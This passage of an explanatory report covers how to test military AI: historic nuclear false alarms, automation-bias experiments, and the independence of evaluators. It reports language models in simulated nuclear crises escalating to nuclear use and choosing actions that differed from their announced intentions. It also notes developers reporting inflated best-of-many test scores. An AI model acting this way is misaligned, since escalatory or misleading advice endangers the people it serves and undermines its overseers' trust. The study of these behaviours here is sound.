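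The attack was a simulation that NORAD was using to test its new computers, and it had reached the live warning display. Early press reports said someone had loaded the wrong training tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander told the head of the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

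Test data caused this alarm, so more testing of the kind NORAD was already doing would not have prevented it. NORAD tested on the live system because it had no separate place to do so. A reviewer who had asked what stopped simulated attacks from reaching the real screens might have found the weakness. The Air Force had accepted the system only two months before the alarm, despite GAO's warnings of serious problems. It later spent $16 million on a separate test facility. GAO judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the 1979 failure had been preventable.

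### A faulty chip in June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The screen cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's command post soon received a warning of its own.

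The cause was a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD set off a second alarm on 6 June when it ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. Yet Harold Brown, the defence secretary, later told President Carter that engineers could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests.

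Testers would have needed luck to catch an intermittent fault like this before the system entered service, but they could easily have caught the poor design that made it dangerous. If they had changed a zero to a two in an outgoing message, they would have seen that nothing compared the altered message with the original and that NORAD could not see what the other command posts were receiving. NORAD later fixed both problems and stopped using attack warnings to check the lines, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that false reports had continued.

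According to Hart and Goldwater, the crews quickly rejected the June warnings because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. In 1979 only the sensor check had helped, because the simulated attack looked realistic and appeared at all four command posts. An AI model that merges data into a coherent account could likewise produce coherent errors.

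The senators also wondered whether the crews could have handled a real attack if false data had come first. There was "an air of confusion" even after the crews had decided the warnings were wrong. False-alarm tests should therefore sometimes include a simulated attack after the false alarm, to see whether the staff notice it.

### Sunlight in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided it was a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that the United States would have attacked with far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites. Ground radar, which would have picked up missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He was right, but anyone using the same reasoning would have missed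 a deliberately small attack.

The satellite had probably detected sunlight. Its designers had chosen a low viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb sunlight reflected from the Earth. But according to a reconstruction published by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, the sun, the American missile fields and the satellite could line up near the autumn equinox so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently responded by dedicating a satellite in a different orbit to early warning, which Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* treats as consistent with this explanation.

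Testing could have caught this fault if it had covered the right days. A test that ran from January to June would have missed the September alignment, and even a year-long test might have missed the fault if the skies had been clear during the alignment. Engineers could also have found the problem by calculating when the sun, the clouds and the satellite would line up, but they would first have had to suspect that clouds could reflect sunlight towards the satellite.

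On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. Forden and colleagues report that Russia's satellites reassured its leaders that no American attack was under way.

The radar correctly detected a real rocket, so a better score in a radar test would not have helped. Testers could have found the weakness only by including the people who receive launch notices in the test. For example, they could have sent a practice notice through the foreign ministry and checked whether it reached the radar crew.

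Of the four alarms, only the 1983 alarm came from a sensor mistaking a natural event for an attack, the kind of error that 300,000 trials on harmless events would measure. Even if those trials produced no false alarms, they would be no evidence that a computer later in the warning chain would pass on the right number or that a clerk would forward a letter. A government that wants at most one false alert a century has to meet that target for the whole chain, including staff and test equipment.

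### Simulated attacks and old recordings

Simulation is the only way to test a warning system against a large attack. Testers can simulate a launch of 2,000 missiles, with some radars destroyed and others jammed, and repeat it with different weather and targets. This helps them find attacks the system would miss, and it lets crews practise. But a simulator may leave out the conditions that cause false alarms. One built in 1982 would probably have included clouds that scattered sunlight but not the mirror-like reflections from clouds that caused a Soviet false alarm in 1983.

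Synthetic data are artificial sensor records that software generates to train or test a model. A computer could produce 300,000 harmless events overnight, avoiding the 300-year wait, but they would not be 300,000 independent trials. Suppose the software makes 1,500 versions of each of 200 basic scenarios, and results within a scenario have a correlation of just 0.1. By the formula for effective sample size used for the ship agent, the events are equivalent to only about 2,000 independent trials. If the model raised no false alarms, the test would show a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 660, and only for the conditions that the software simulates.

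If the same software generates both the training data and the test data, a detector can score well by learning patterns specific to that software. Testers can check for this by comparing the detector's accuracy on synthetic events with its accuracy on real recordings. If it is much more accurate on the synthetic events, its score on them is a poor guide to how it will perform in service.

Replaying recordings of past events avoids many of these problems because the data are real. Testers can also compare the new system with the old one on the same readings. Fifty years of recordings at 1,000 events a year would provide 50,000 trials, enough to show a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 17,000 if the system raised no false alarms. However, the developers would have to keep those recordings out of the training data, and the older ones would come from sensors that have since changed.

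Records of the events most useful for testing may not exist. Before June 1980, NORAD did not log the false messages its own computers produced, although its officials guessed there were two or three a year. Even accounts of famous alarms conflict. The National Security Archive says that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a night-time call about 2,200 incoming missiles in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates the call to June 1980. Replay also cannot test whether a system would detect a nuclear attack, because no recording of one exists.

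### Silent running

In silent running, a new system receives the same live data as the existing one, but its alerts go only to testers. This probably provides the best available evidence about false alarms, because the data are real and current and testers can find problems they did not anticipate. A silent trial running through the autumn of 1983 could have caught the false alarm caused by reflected sunlight before any alert reached a duty officer.

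It is slow, though. If the system processed 1,000 events in a year without a false alert, that would show only that its false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 333, so it could still raise as many as three false alerts a year. If engineers replaced the AI model every six months, each version would process only 500 events, and testers could not simply add the results together.

Testers can learn more from each event by measuring how close the system came to an alert. Suppose it gives every event a score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 90. A year in which no harmless event scored above 30 is more reassuring than one in which a dozen scored above 85. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 from such scores, however, statisticians have to assume that very high scores become rarer in the same way that moderately high ones do. The 1983 alarm shows the risk in that assumption, because an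 unusual alignment produced a much stronger signal than ordinary clouds did.

Officers don't see the system's alerts during silent running, so the trial also provides no evidence about whether they would defer to the system in service. It also doesn't show whether the old system's data would still be available, and its crews still practised, once the new one took over. Testers would need separate exercises to test these things, on equipment that cannot send a message to a real command post.

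None of these methods can establish a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for an AI model alone within a useful time. Together they could support a more limited use, such as having the model flag events that deserve a closer look while the existing sensors, software and crews continue to assess every event as before. Approval would then depend mainly on showing that the model could not suppress or alter the existing warnings, which is much easier to test. It would still be worth checking whether crews begin to neglect events the model ranks low.

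### What is known about AI in nuclear warning

Public evidence about AI in nuclear warning is thin and partly contradictory. The Federation of American Scientists says early-warning sensors already use simple AI. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute are more cautious. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write that several nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning, but that nobody has yet directly linked AI to the systems that would let a state launch its missiles before incoming warheads land.

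Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as AI. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) distinguishes the rule-based programs that nuclear forces have used since the Cold War from deep-learning models, which find patterns in large amounts of data. A rule-based program works well on inputs its rules cover and badly on others. A deep-learning model can handle more varied inputs, but it can also detect objects that are not there.

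Engineers can read a rule and work out which signals would trigger it, so they do not have to rely entirely on trials. They cannot do this with a deep-learning model, which makes the 300,000 trials harder to avoid. A rule-based program can still raise a false alarm, even when it follows its rules perfectly, if its sensor is picking up sunlight.

Scarce data are a problem for developers as well as testers. Messmer points out that there have been few nuclear crises to learn from and that peacetime data differ from crisis data. A model might therefore learn that certain kinds of troop movements and radio traffic are harmless, because they always were in its training data, and then miss the same signs before an attack.

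Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, suggests using several algorithms trained on different data and ensuring that the warning system still works without AI. Keeping the system usable without AI is clearly sound, but using several algorithms helps only if they make different mistakes. Two models trained on different months of data from the same satellite could both mistake reflected sunlight for a missile, and their agreement would make the error more convincing.

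Military leaders still have reasons to want AI in early warning. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could speed up data processing and sharing with allies, although he also called for research into cascading errors. Neighbouring states face even greater time pressure. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the May 2025 conflict the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI. But 30 to 45 seconds leaves little chance for an independent sensor to confirm a warning, so the false-alarm rate of a single system would matter much more.

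### What pledges of human control cover

France, Britain and the United States jointly committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States also endorsed a non-binding international document in 2024 that includes the same principle. American law also states a policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

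Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea as of October 2025. Nobody has a simple way to verify the existing pledges of human control, and each government can decide for itself what human control means.

Commitments to keep humans in control do little to make a warning more reliable. People were in control during all four historical alarms, and the warnings were still wrong. A president who alone can order a launch may do so because of a false report. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that such commitments can create a false sense of security and favours a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year. No one could confirm a risk that small by observation. Analysts would have to calculate it from the failure rates of separate safeguards, and the result would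 depend heavily on whether those safeguards can fail together.

The 2022 commitment goes further than the others because it covers actions critical to "informing" decisions on nuclear use as well as actions critical to carrying them out. These could include assessing a missile warning. But governments have not said which actions they mean, so it is unclear whether an officer who approves an AI model's assessment without seeing the sensor data would satisfy the commitment.

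Defenders of the pledges can fairly reply that people stopped all four alarms from becoming wars. After the 1980 alarms, Brown assured Carter that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible action. Human judgement is a further check on the sensors, but like a second sensor, it helps most when it does not share their errors. The American crews cleared their alarms by checking data directly from the satellites and radars. If software merges those data into a single confidence score before anyone sees them, an officer with full authority over the decision may have nothing to check the score against.

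## The quality of the advice and how people use it

An officer using a machine's assessment can err by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. Testers therefore have to measure how good the advice is separately from how well people tell good advice from bad. A single score for the people and the tool together does not show which of them needs to improve. If analysts using a targeting tool make the right call 85 percent of the time, the tool may be poor and the analysts good at catching its errors, in which case the software needs improving. Alternatively, the tool may be excellent and the analysts may often overrule it when it is right, in which case they need better training.

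The quality of a language model's advice on how to respond to a crisis is much harder to measure than the accuracy of an image detector. Researchers have mostly studied such models by having them take part in simulated crises or answer questions about invented ones.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early example, ran simulations in which eight language-model agents made foreign-policy decisions and reacted to one another without human oversight. The researchers scored how far each simulation escalated, and several models tended to escalate. Those models are long out of date, but later studies have kept the basic approach.

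The most detailed recent study is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and told only the side that had the accident.

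At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule had raised a lesser nuclear action to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, it was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it won six of eight games and used nuclear weapons in all eight. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900.

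The rules of the game explain some of this. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A concession therefore lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. The models also received descriptions of the leaders they were playing, one of whom had a high tolerance for risk. It is not surprising that the models rarely backed down, and the 95 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real staff.

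All three models played under the same rules, so the rules do not explain why they played so differently. The effect of deadlines is also harder to dismiss. However, each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the rest of the scenario. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

### A benchmark of foreign-policy choices

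In a benchmark, every model answers the same fixed questions, so models are easier to compare than in a game, where each move changes the next. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 short scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country wants to overturn a border treaty and can either accept the treaty or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers varied the countries in the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models from 2024.

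Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force most often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. A larger version of Llama 3.1 was much less likely to recommend force than the 8B version, so models from the same family can give quite different advice.

The advice also depended on which country it was for. When the only choices were to use force or not, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. The researchers got largely the same results when they repeated the analysis using only scenarios that all five countries shared. A 2026 conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, added a DeepSeek model. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain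 and France than to China and Russia.

The answers also depended on how many options the question offered. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended using force when it had two options, but it usually chose to threaten force when that was added as a third. A tester who used only the two-option version would have called the model aggressive, although a real staff would almost always have more than two options.

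### From a simulation to a fielded system

A fielded system differs from these experiments in almost every respect that affects its behaviour. It advises a person instead of playing a national leader, draws on real intelligence, takes its instructions from the force that uses it, and faces a real government instead of another language model. No game can therefore provide the error rate that an authorising official needs.

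Games are more useful for identifying behaviour to test for in the actual system. Given Payne's results, testers could give a planning tool the same intelligence with and without a deadline and check whether its recommendation changes. Based on the benchmark, they could also swap the countries' names and add or remove options. Testers do not need to know the right answer to run these tests. If the tool recommends a blockade when the order includes "reply by 18:00" and negotiations when there is no deadline, they should find out why.

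A change in the advice is sometimes justified by a change in the scenario. A shorter deadline can rule out slow options, and Britain and India have different allies and forces. Testers would need to ask experts in advance which changes to a scenario should affect the advice.

CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends that defence agencies use its benchmark to evaluate models before deployment. The benchmark is a reasonable quick first check each time a force replaces its model, but it is not a substitute for tests on the actual system.

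### Why less escalatory does not mean correct

A model that always recommended restraint would get a perfect score on an escalation scale without using the intelligence it was given, just as a warning system that never raised an alert would have no false alarms. The most restrained model is therefore not necessarily the safest. Jensen and colleagues do not claim that their benchmark measures correctness. They state that it has no "ground truth", meaning no agreed set of right answers, because good choices in foreign policy depend on a government's goals and are open to dispute.

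The air base from the earlier example shows why restraint can be wrong. Three reports suggest that missile launchers are moving, and the duty officer can disperse the aircraft, strike the launchers, or do neither. Let p be the probability of an attack, c the cost of acting if no attack is coming, and L the extra loss from failing to act if one is. Acting is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when:

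p > c / (c + L)

Suppose an unnecessary dispersal does 1 unit of harm and leaving the aircraft in place during an attack does 50. The officer should disperse them if the probability of attack is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. A mistaken strike could start a war, so suppose it does 10 times as much harm as failing to strike before a real attack. The officer should then strike only if the probability is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

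At a probability of 30 percent, the right advice is to disperse the aircraft but not to strike. A model that recommended neither would be less escalatory but would leave the aircraft exposed, while one that recommended both would risk starting a war.

This also suggests a way to test advice that has no agreed right answer. Testers can assess the estimate of what is happening separately from the recommendation about what to do. They can check the estimate against past events. If a model gives a probability of 30 percent in 200 old cases, about 60 should have turned out to be real. Past attacks are rare, so this check works better for questions such as whether a unit will move within a day. Commanders and governments are responsible for judging how bad each kind of error would be, and they can do this in advance. Testers can then check whether the recommendation follows from the estimate and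 those judgements.

Payne's games included a test of this kind, because each prediction of the opponent's next move could be checked against the actual move. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on the escalation scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed. Some of the worst errors came in games with deadlines, when a model identified signs of danger but still predicted restraint. A staff officer would want to know that a model could underestimate an opponent in this way, even if its own recommendations were always cautious.

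### Experiments on automation bias

Good advice helps only if people use it well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested whether people rely on AI advice too little or too much, in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly. If the same pattern holds in a military headquarters, a short introductory course could lead staff to trust AI more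 without making them much better at spotting its errors.

Three years later, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

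When the AI was wrong on the easier images, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the cadets' better scores in the practice rounds and stronger background in AI. This is encouraging because it suggests that the next generation of American officers will not simply do what the software recommends.

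The result on algorithm aversion is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which should give about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include almost all of them, even those in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The researchers accept that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

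Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for a source still in testing). The researchers see this as well-judged trust, but the source described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to a label. Approving a real tool could have the same effect, as staff who hear that it has passed its tests may check it less, including on tasks that the tests never covered.

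Several features of the experiment probably made it easier to resist bad advice than it would be in service. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation, while an analyst working from a ranked list sees the software's answer first. The AI was wrong half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate. The cadets also had nothing at stake and only 10 images to judge. The study did not cover what people miss when the software flags nothing, which matters a great deal for a system meant to raise alerts.

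### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The US Navy's inquiry described the system's part more narrowly. Aegis had recorded the plane climbing along a commercial air route and broadcasting a civilian code. Although the correct altitude was available, members of the crew reported that the plane was descending towards them, and linked it to a code used by Iranian fighters. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort what they saw.

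The opposite happened with the Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. The British inquiry into the loss of one of them, a Tornado, found that Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. A Pentagon advisory panel later criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and called for more operator involvement.

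People made the final decision in both cases. If the Navy had responded to the Vincennes by telling crews to trust their computers more, that instruction would have made an error like the Patriot crew's more likely. Two accidents also cannot show how often crews make either mistake, because inquiries rarely examine cases where an operator handled the advice correctly.

### The school in Minab

The public record on the February 2026 school strike in Minab, Iran, is still incomplete. Published death tolls range from 157 to at least 175. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that a Tomahawk missile hit the school, which stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated the school from the compound.

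The best-supported explanation is an out-of-date record. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and noted this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. It is unclear whether Central Command carried out an optional check of the underlying intelligence before the strike.

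Accounts of AI's part in the Minab strike differ. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Maven targeting platform recommended the site. In *Humans — not AI* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials blamed human analysts and said the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Both accounts could be true, since Maven could have recommended a site that people had wrongly listed.

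The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Officials familiar with it reportedly described a chain of failures that included old intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. However, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that AI independently chose the school. No one has made public what the person who approved the strike saw, or how long they had to look at it. The case is therefore weak evidence about automation bias.

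The Maven case is better evidence about the limits of human checking. A reviewer who compared Maven's recommendation with the target database would have found that they agreed, because both contained the same error. A current satellite image or an internet search could have exposed it. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could help if the software checks sources that the target database does not use.

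### A trial of people, software and both together

Suppose a force wants to test a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer to one question: is this building in military use? The testers collect several hundred buildings whose use somebody has confirmed on the ground, and run the trial in three ways:

- Analysts work alone, with the imagery and databases they use now.
- The software works alone on the same buildings.
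- Analysts work with the software and make the final call.

Testers need results from analysts working alone to know whether the tool improves on current practice. Comparing the tool's results when it works alone with those of analysts using it shows whether the analysts add anything. No analyst should see the same building twice, and those working alone should have as much time as those with the tool. The testers should also record how long each decision takes, since a tool that halves the time without changing accuracy could still be worth having.

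The time limit in a trial should match the pace of real operations. A cell that must review 1,000 targets in 24 hours gets one every 86 seconds. If 20 analysts share the work and each target needs only one of them, each analyst has about 29 minutes per target. A trial that allows half an hour per target provides little evidence about a campaign in which analysts have one minute for each. Sessions should also last as long as a real shift, because people check less carefully when they are tired.

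Testers need to include wrong advice to measure whether analysts catch it. The best source is the tool's own mistakes from the software-only trial, because they are the errors analysts would meet in service. Testers can also plant other types of error, such as a stale database record, two reports that came from the same source, or a military building that the tool failed to flag. Some errors should appear in every database connected to the tool, so that analysts can find them only by checking other sources.

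Too many errors would spoil the trial, because analysts who keep finding mistakes become suspicious and check more than they would in service. If the tool is normally wrong one time in 10, it should be wrong about one time in 10 in the trial. The testers then need many analysts. Forty analysts who each judge 100 buildings would see 400 pieces of wrong advice between them, 10 each. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so with a correlation of 0.2, the formula for effective sample size gives:

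400 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 143

If the analysts reject 60 percent of the wrong advice, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With five analysts, it would be about 23 points, too wide to support more than a few conclusions.

Testers could also tell half the analysts that the tool had passed extensive tests and tell the other half nothing. A large difference in how often the two groups rejected wrong advice would be a reason to word the approval notice carefully. Testers could also have some analysts record their own answer before they see the tool's. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes people check the output independently. Checking this way takes longer, and the trial would show whether the extra accuracy was worth the time.

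### When a person improves on the software

If the tool is right 90 percent of the time, it gives correct advice on 900 of 1,000 buildings and wrong advice on the other 100. If analysts accept 95 percent of the correct advice, they get 855 of those 900 buildings right and wrongly overrule the tool on the other 45. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always gives them the right answer.

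The analysts have introduced 45 new errors, so they have to catch more than 45 of the tool's 100 mistakes to do better than the tool alone. If they catch 60, the team is right 91.5 percent of the time. If they catch only 20, the team is right 87.5 percent of the time, and the force would have made fewer mistakes by following the tool every time.

The general rule uses p for the software's accuracy, a for the share of correct advice that people accept, and r for the share of wrong advice that they reject. The team's accuracy is ap + r(1 − p), which is higher than p only if:

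r > p(1 − a) / (1 − p)

The better the software, the harder this becomes. With a at 95 percent, the thresholds are:

| Accuracy of the software | Share of wrong advice that people must reject |
|---|---|
| 60% | more than 7.5% |
| 80% | more than 20% |
| 90% | more than 45% |
| 95% | more than 95% |
| 99% | impossible |

At 99 percent accuracy, the software makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases. The analysts add about 50 of their own, so they would make the results worse even if they caught all 10 of the software's mistakes.

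The cadets seem to have done far better than this requires, switching to wrong advice only about 8 percent of the time. But they did not reject all of the other 92 percent, because some had already made the same mistake as the AI and kept their answer. The AI was also wrong in half the rounds, so it would be unsafe to assume that analysts would do as well with a tool that is right nine times out of 10.

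Overall accuracy can also be the wrong measure, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose that 50 of the tool's 100 errors label a civilian building as military and 50 miss a military one. The analysts catch 30 of the false military labels and none of the missed targets, and they wrongly reject 45 correct military labels. The team is right 88.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the software alone. But civilian buildings labelled as military have fallen from 50 to 20, while missed targets have risen from 50 to 95. Most commanders should prefer that result, and the law on protecting civilians supports that preference. Testers therefore have to report each type of error separately.

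### Does a human in the loop make weaker testing acceptable?

Officials often answer concerns about military AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. Applied to testing, this implies that the software does not need to be very reliable because someone will catch its mistakes. People stopped all four of the nuclear false alarms described earlier, which is some evidence for this view.

The formula shows when the argument works. Suppose that analysts accept 95 percent of correct advice and reject 90 percent of wrong advice. The team is then right 94.5 percent of the time with software that is 90 percent accurate, and still right 93 percent of the time with software that is only 60 percent accurate. The lower accuracy is realistic, since Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy. A force with analysts this good could tolerate a lot of uncertainty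 about its software.

If the analysts reject only 20 percent of wrong advice, the team's accuracy is 87.5 percent with the better software and 65 percent with the worse. Whether weak testing of the software is acceptable therefore depends on how often people catch its mistakes, and a force can learn that only by testing people and software together. Relying on a human in the loop replaces tests of the software with tests of the team, which are usually slower and more expensive because they need trained staff.

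Analysts who are right 90 to 95 percent of the time whatever the software recommends would probably be about as accurate without it, so its main benefit would be speed. But analysts need time to check advice properly, and a force that uses the software to move faster or cut staff leaves them less time, which tends to make their checks less reliable.

As with missile warning, people are least likely to catch errors that affect their own sources, so software tests still have to cover those errors.

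A human in the loop is still worth having, because a person can refuse an unlawful order, notice something no tester anticipated, and answer for the decision afterwards. Accuracy scores don't measure any of this. An official who relies on that person to catch the software's mistakes should write the conditions into the approval, including the minimum time per decision and the independent sources the analyst must be able to consult. If a campaign speeds up and analysts get 30 seconds per building instead of the five minutes they had in the trial, the approval should lapse until someone has tested them at the new pace.

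## Who evaluates, and how independent they are

The people who design a trial of a targeting tool can make the trial easy or hard by choosing the time limit and the sources analysts may check. They often have a stake in the result, so the authorising official should know who they were.

Independent evaluation is evaluation by a body that neither built the system nor answers for its cost, schedule or adoption. Few evaluators fit this definition completely. Four questions show how close one comes:

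- Who pays? A testing firm that hopes for more work from the same client has a reason to go easy on it.
- Who controls access to the system and the data? Evaluators cannot find faults in a version they never see.
- Who can publish the results or report them to someone more senior? A damaging finding achieves little if the only reader is the manager whose programme it damages.
- Who can stop a deployment? Most evaluators can only advise.

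The table applies these questions to six evaluators. One of them, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a Commerce Department body that tests AI models for risks to national security.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access | Who sees the results | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | The developer | Whoever the developer or the contract chooses | Can decline to sell |
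| Programme office | The programme | The programme office, within the contract | Acquisition officials | Can reject a release |
| Service test organisation | The service, often from programme funds | The service | Service leaders, and the Director for larger programmes | None |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | The Pentagon | The Director, by law, for the Pentagon's own records | The defence secretary and Congress | Can hold up some tests and production decisions |
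| CAISI | The Commerce Department | The developer, unless the model is open to download | The developer, the government and sometimes the public | None |
| Outside evaluators | Grants or clients | The developer or the Pentagon | Often the public, if the contract allows | None |

### Developers and programme offices

A developer knows its model better than anyone else and can test it earliest, but it also chooses which results to release. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time and the developer runs 20 separate tests of 400 questions each. The standard deviation of each score is:

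√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

Scores therefore typically vary by about 2 percentage points by chance, and the best of the 20 will on average be nearly 4 points too high, so the developer could truthfully advertise a score of 84 percent. A buyer can prevent this by choosing the test in advance or asking for all 20 results.

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that a defence official would not say whether or how the department had vetted the models first, but said it would assess their risks during prototyping.

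Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights. With the weights, government testers can run the model on their own computers, keep the version fixed and hide the test questions from the company. Anthropic has said that it does not share its weights. Companies have good reason to refuse, since anyone who stole the weights would have the model. A compromise is to install a fixed version on a government network where the company cannot see the questions, but testers still could not examine the model's internal workings.

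The programme office can reject a bad release, which is more power than most evaluators have. But its superiors judge it largely on cost and schedule, and a failed test delays the programme. Suppose the specification requires a detector to find 90 percent of vehicles, and it finds the vehicle in 890 of 1,000 test images. If the office drops 12 of the 110 misses as unrepresentative, the score becomes 890 out of 988, just over 90 percent. The office might be right to drop them, but someone with no stake in the schedule should decide.

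The services' test organisations are outside the programme office's chain of command and employ people who know how units fight, so they are well placed to notice when a trial is too easy. But they answer to the leaders of the service that wants the system.

### Why Congress created the Director's office

Before 1983, the Pentagon official who oversaw operational testing reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also responsible for developing weapons. Members of both parties in Congress suspected that unfavourable results were not reaching the people who decided what to buy. They created a separate director of operational testing to advise the defence secretary, according to MeriTalk.

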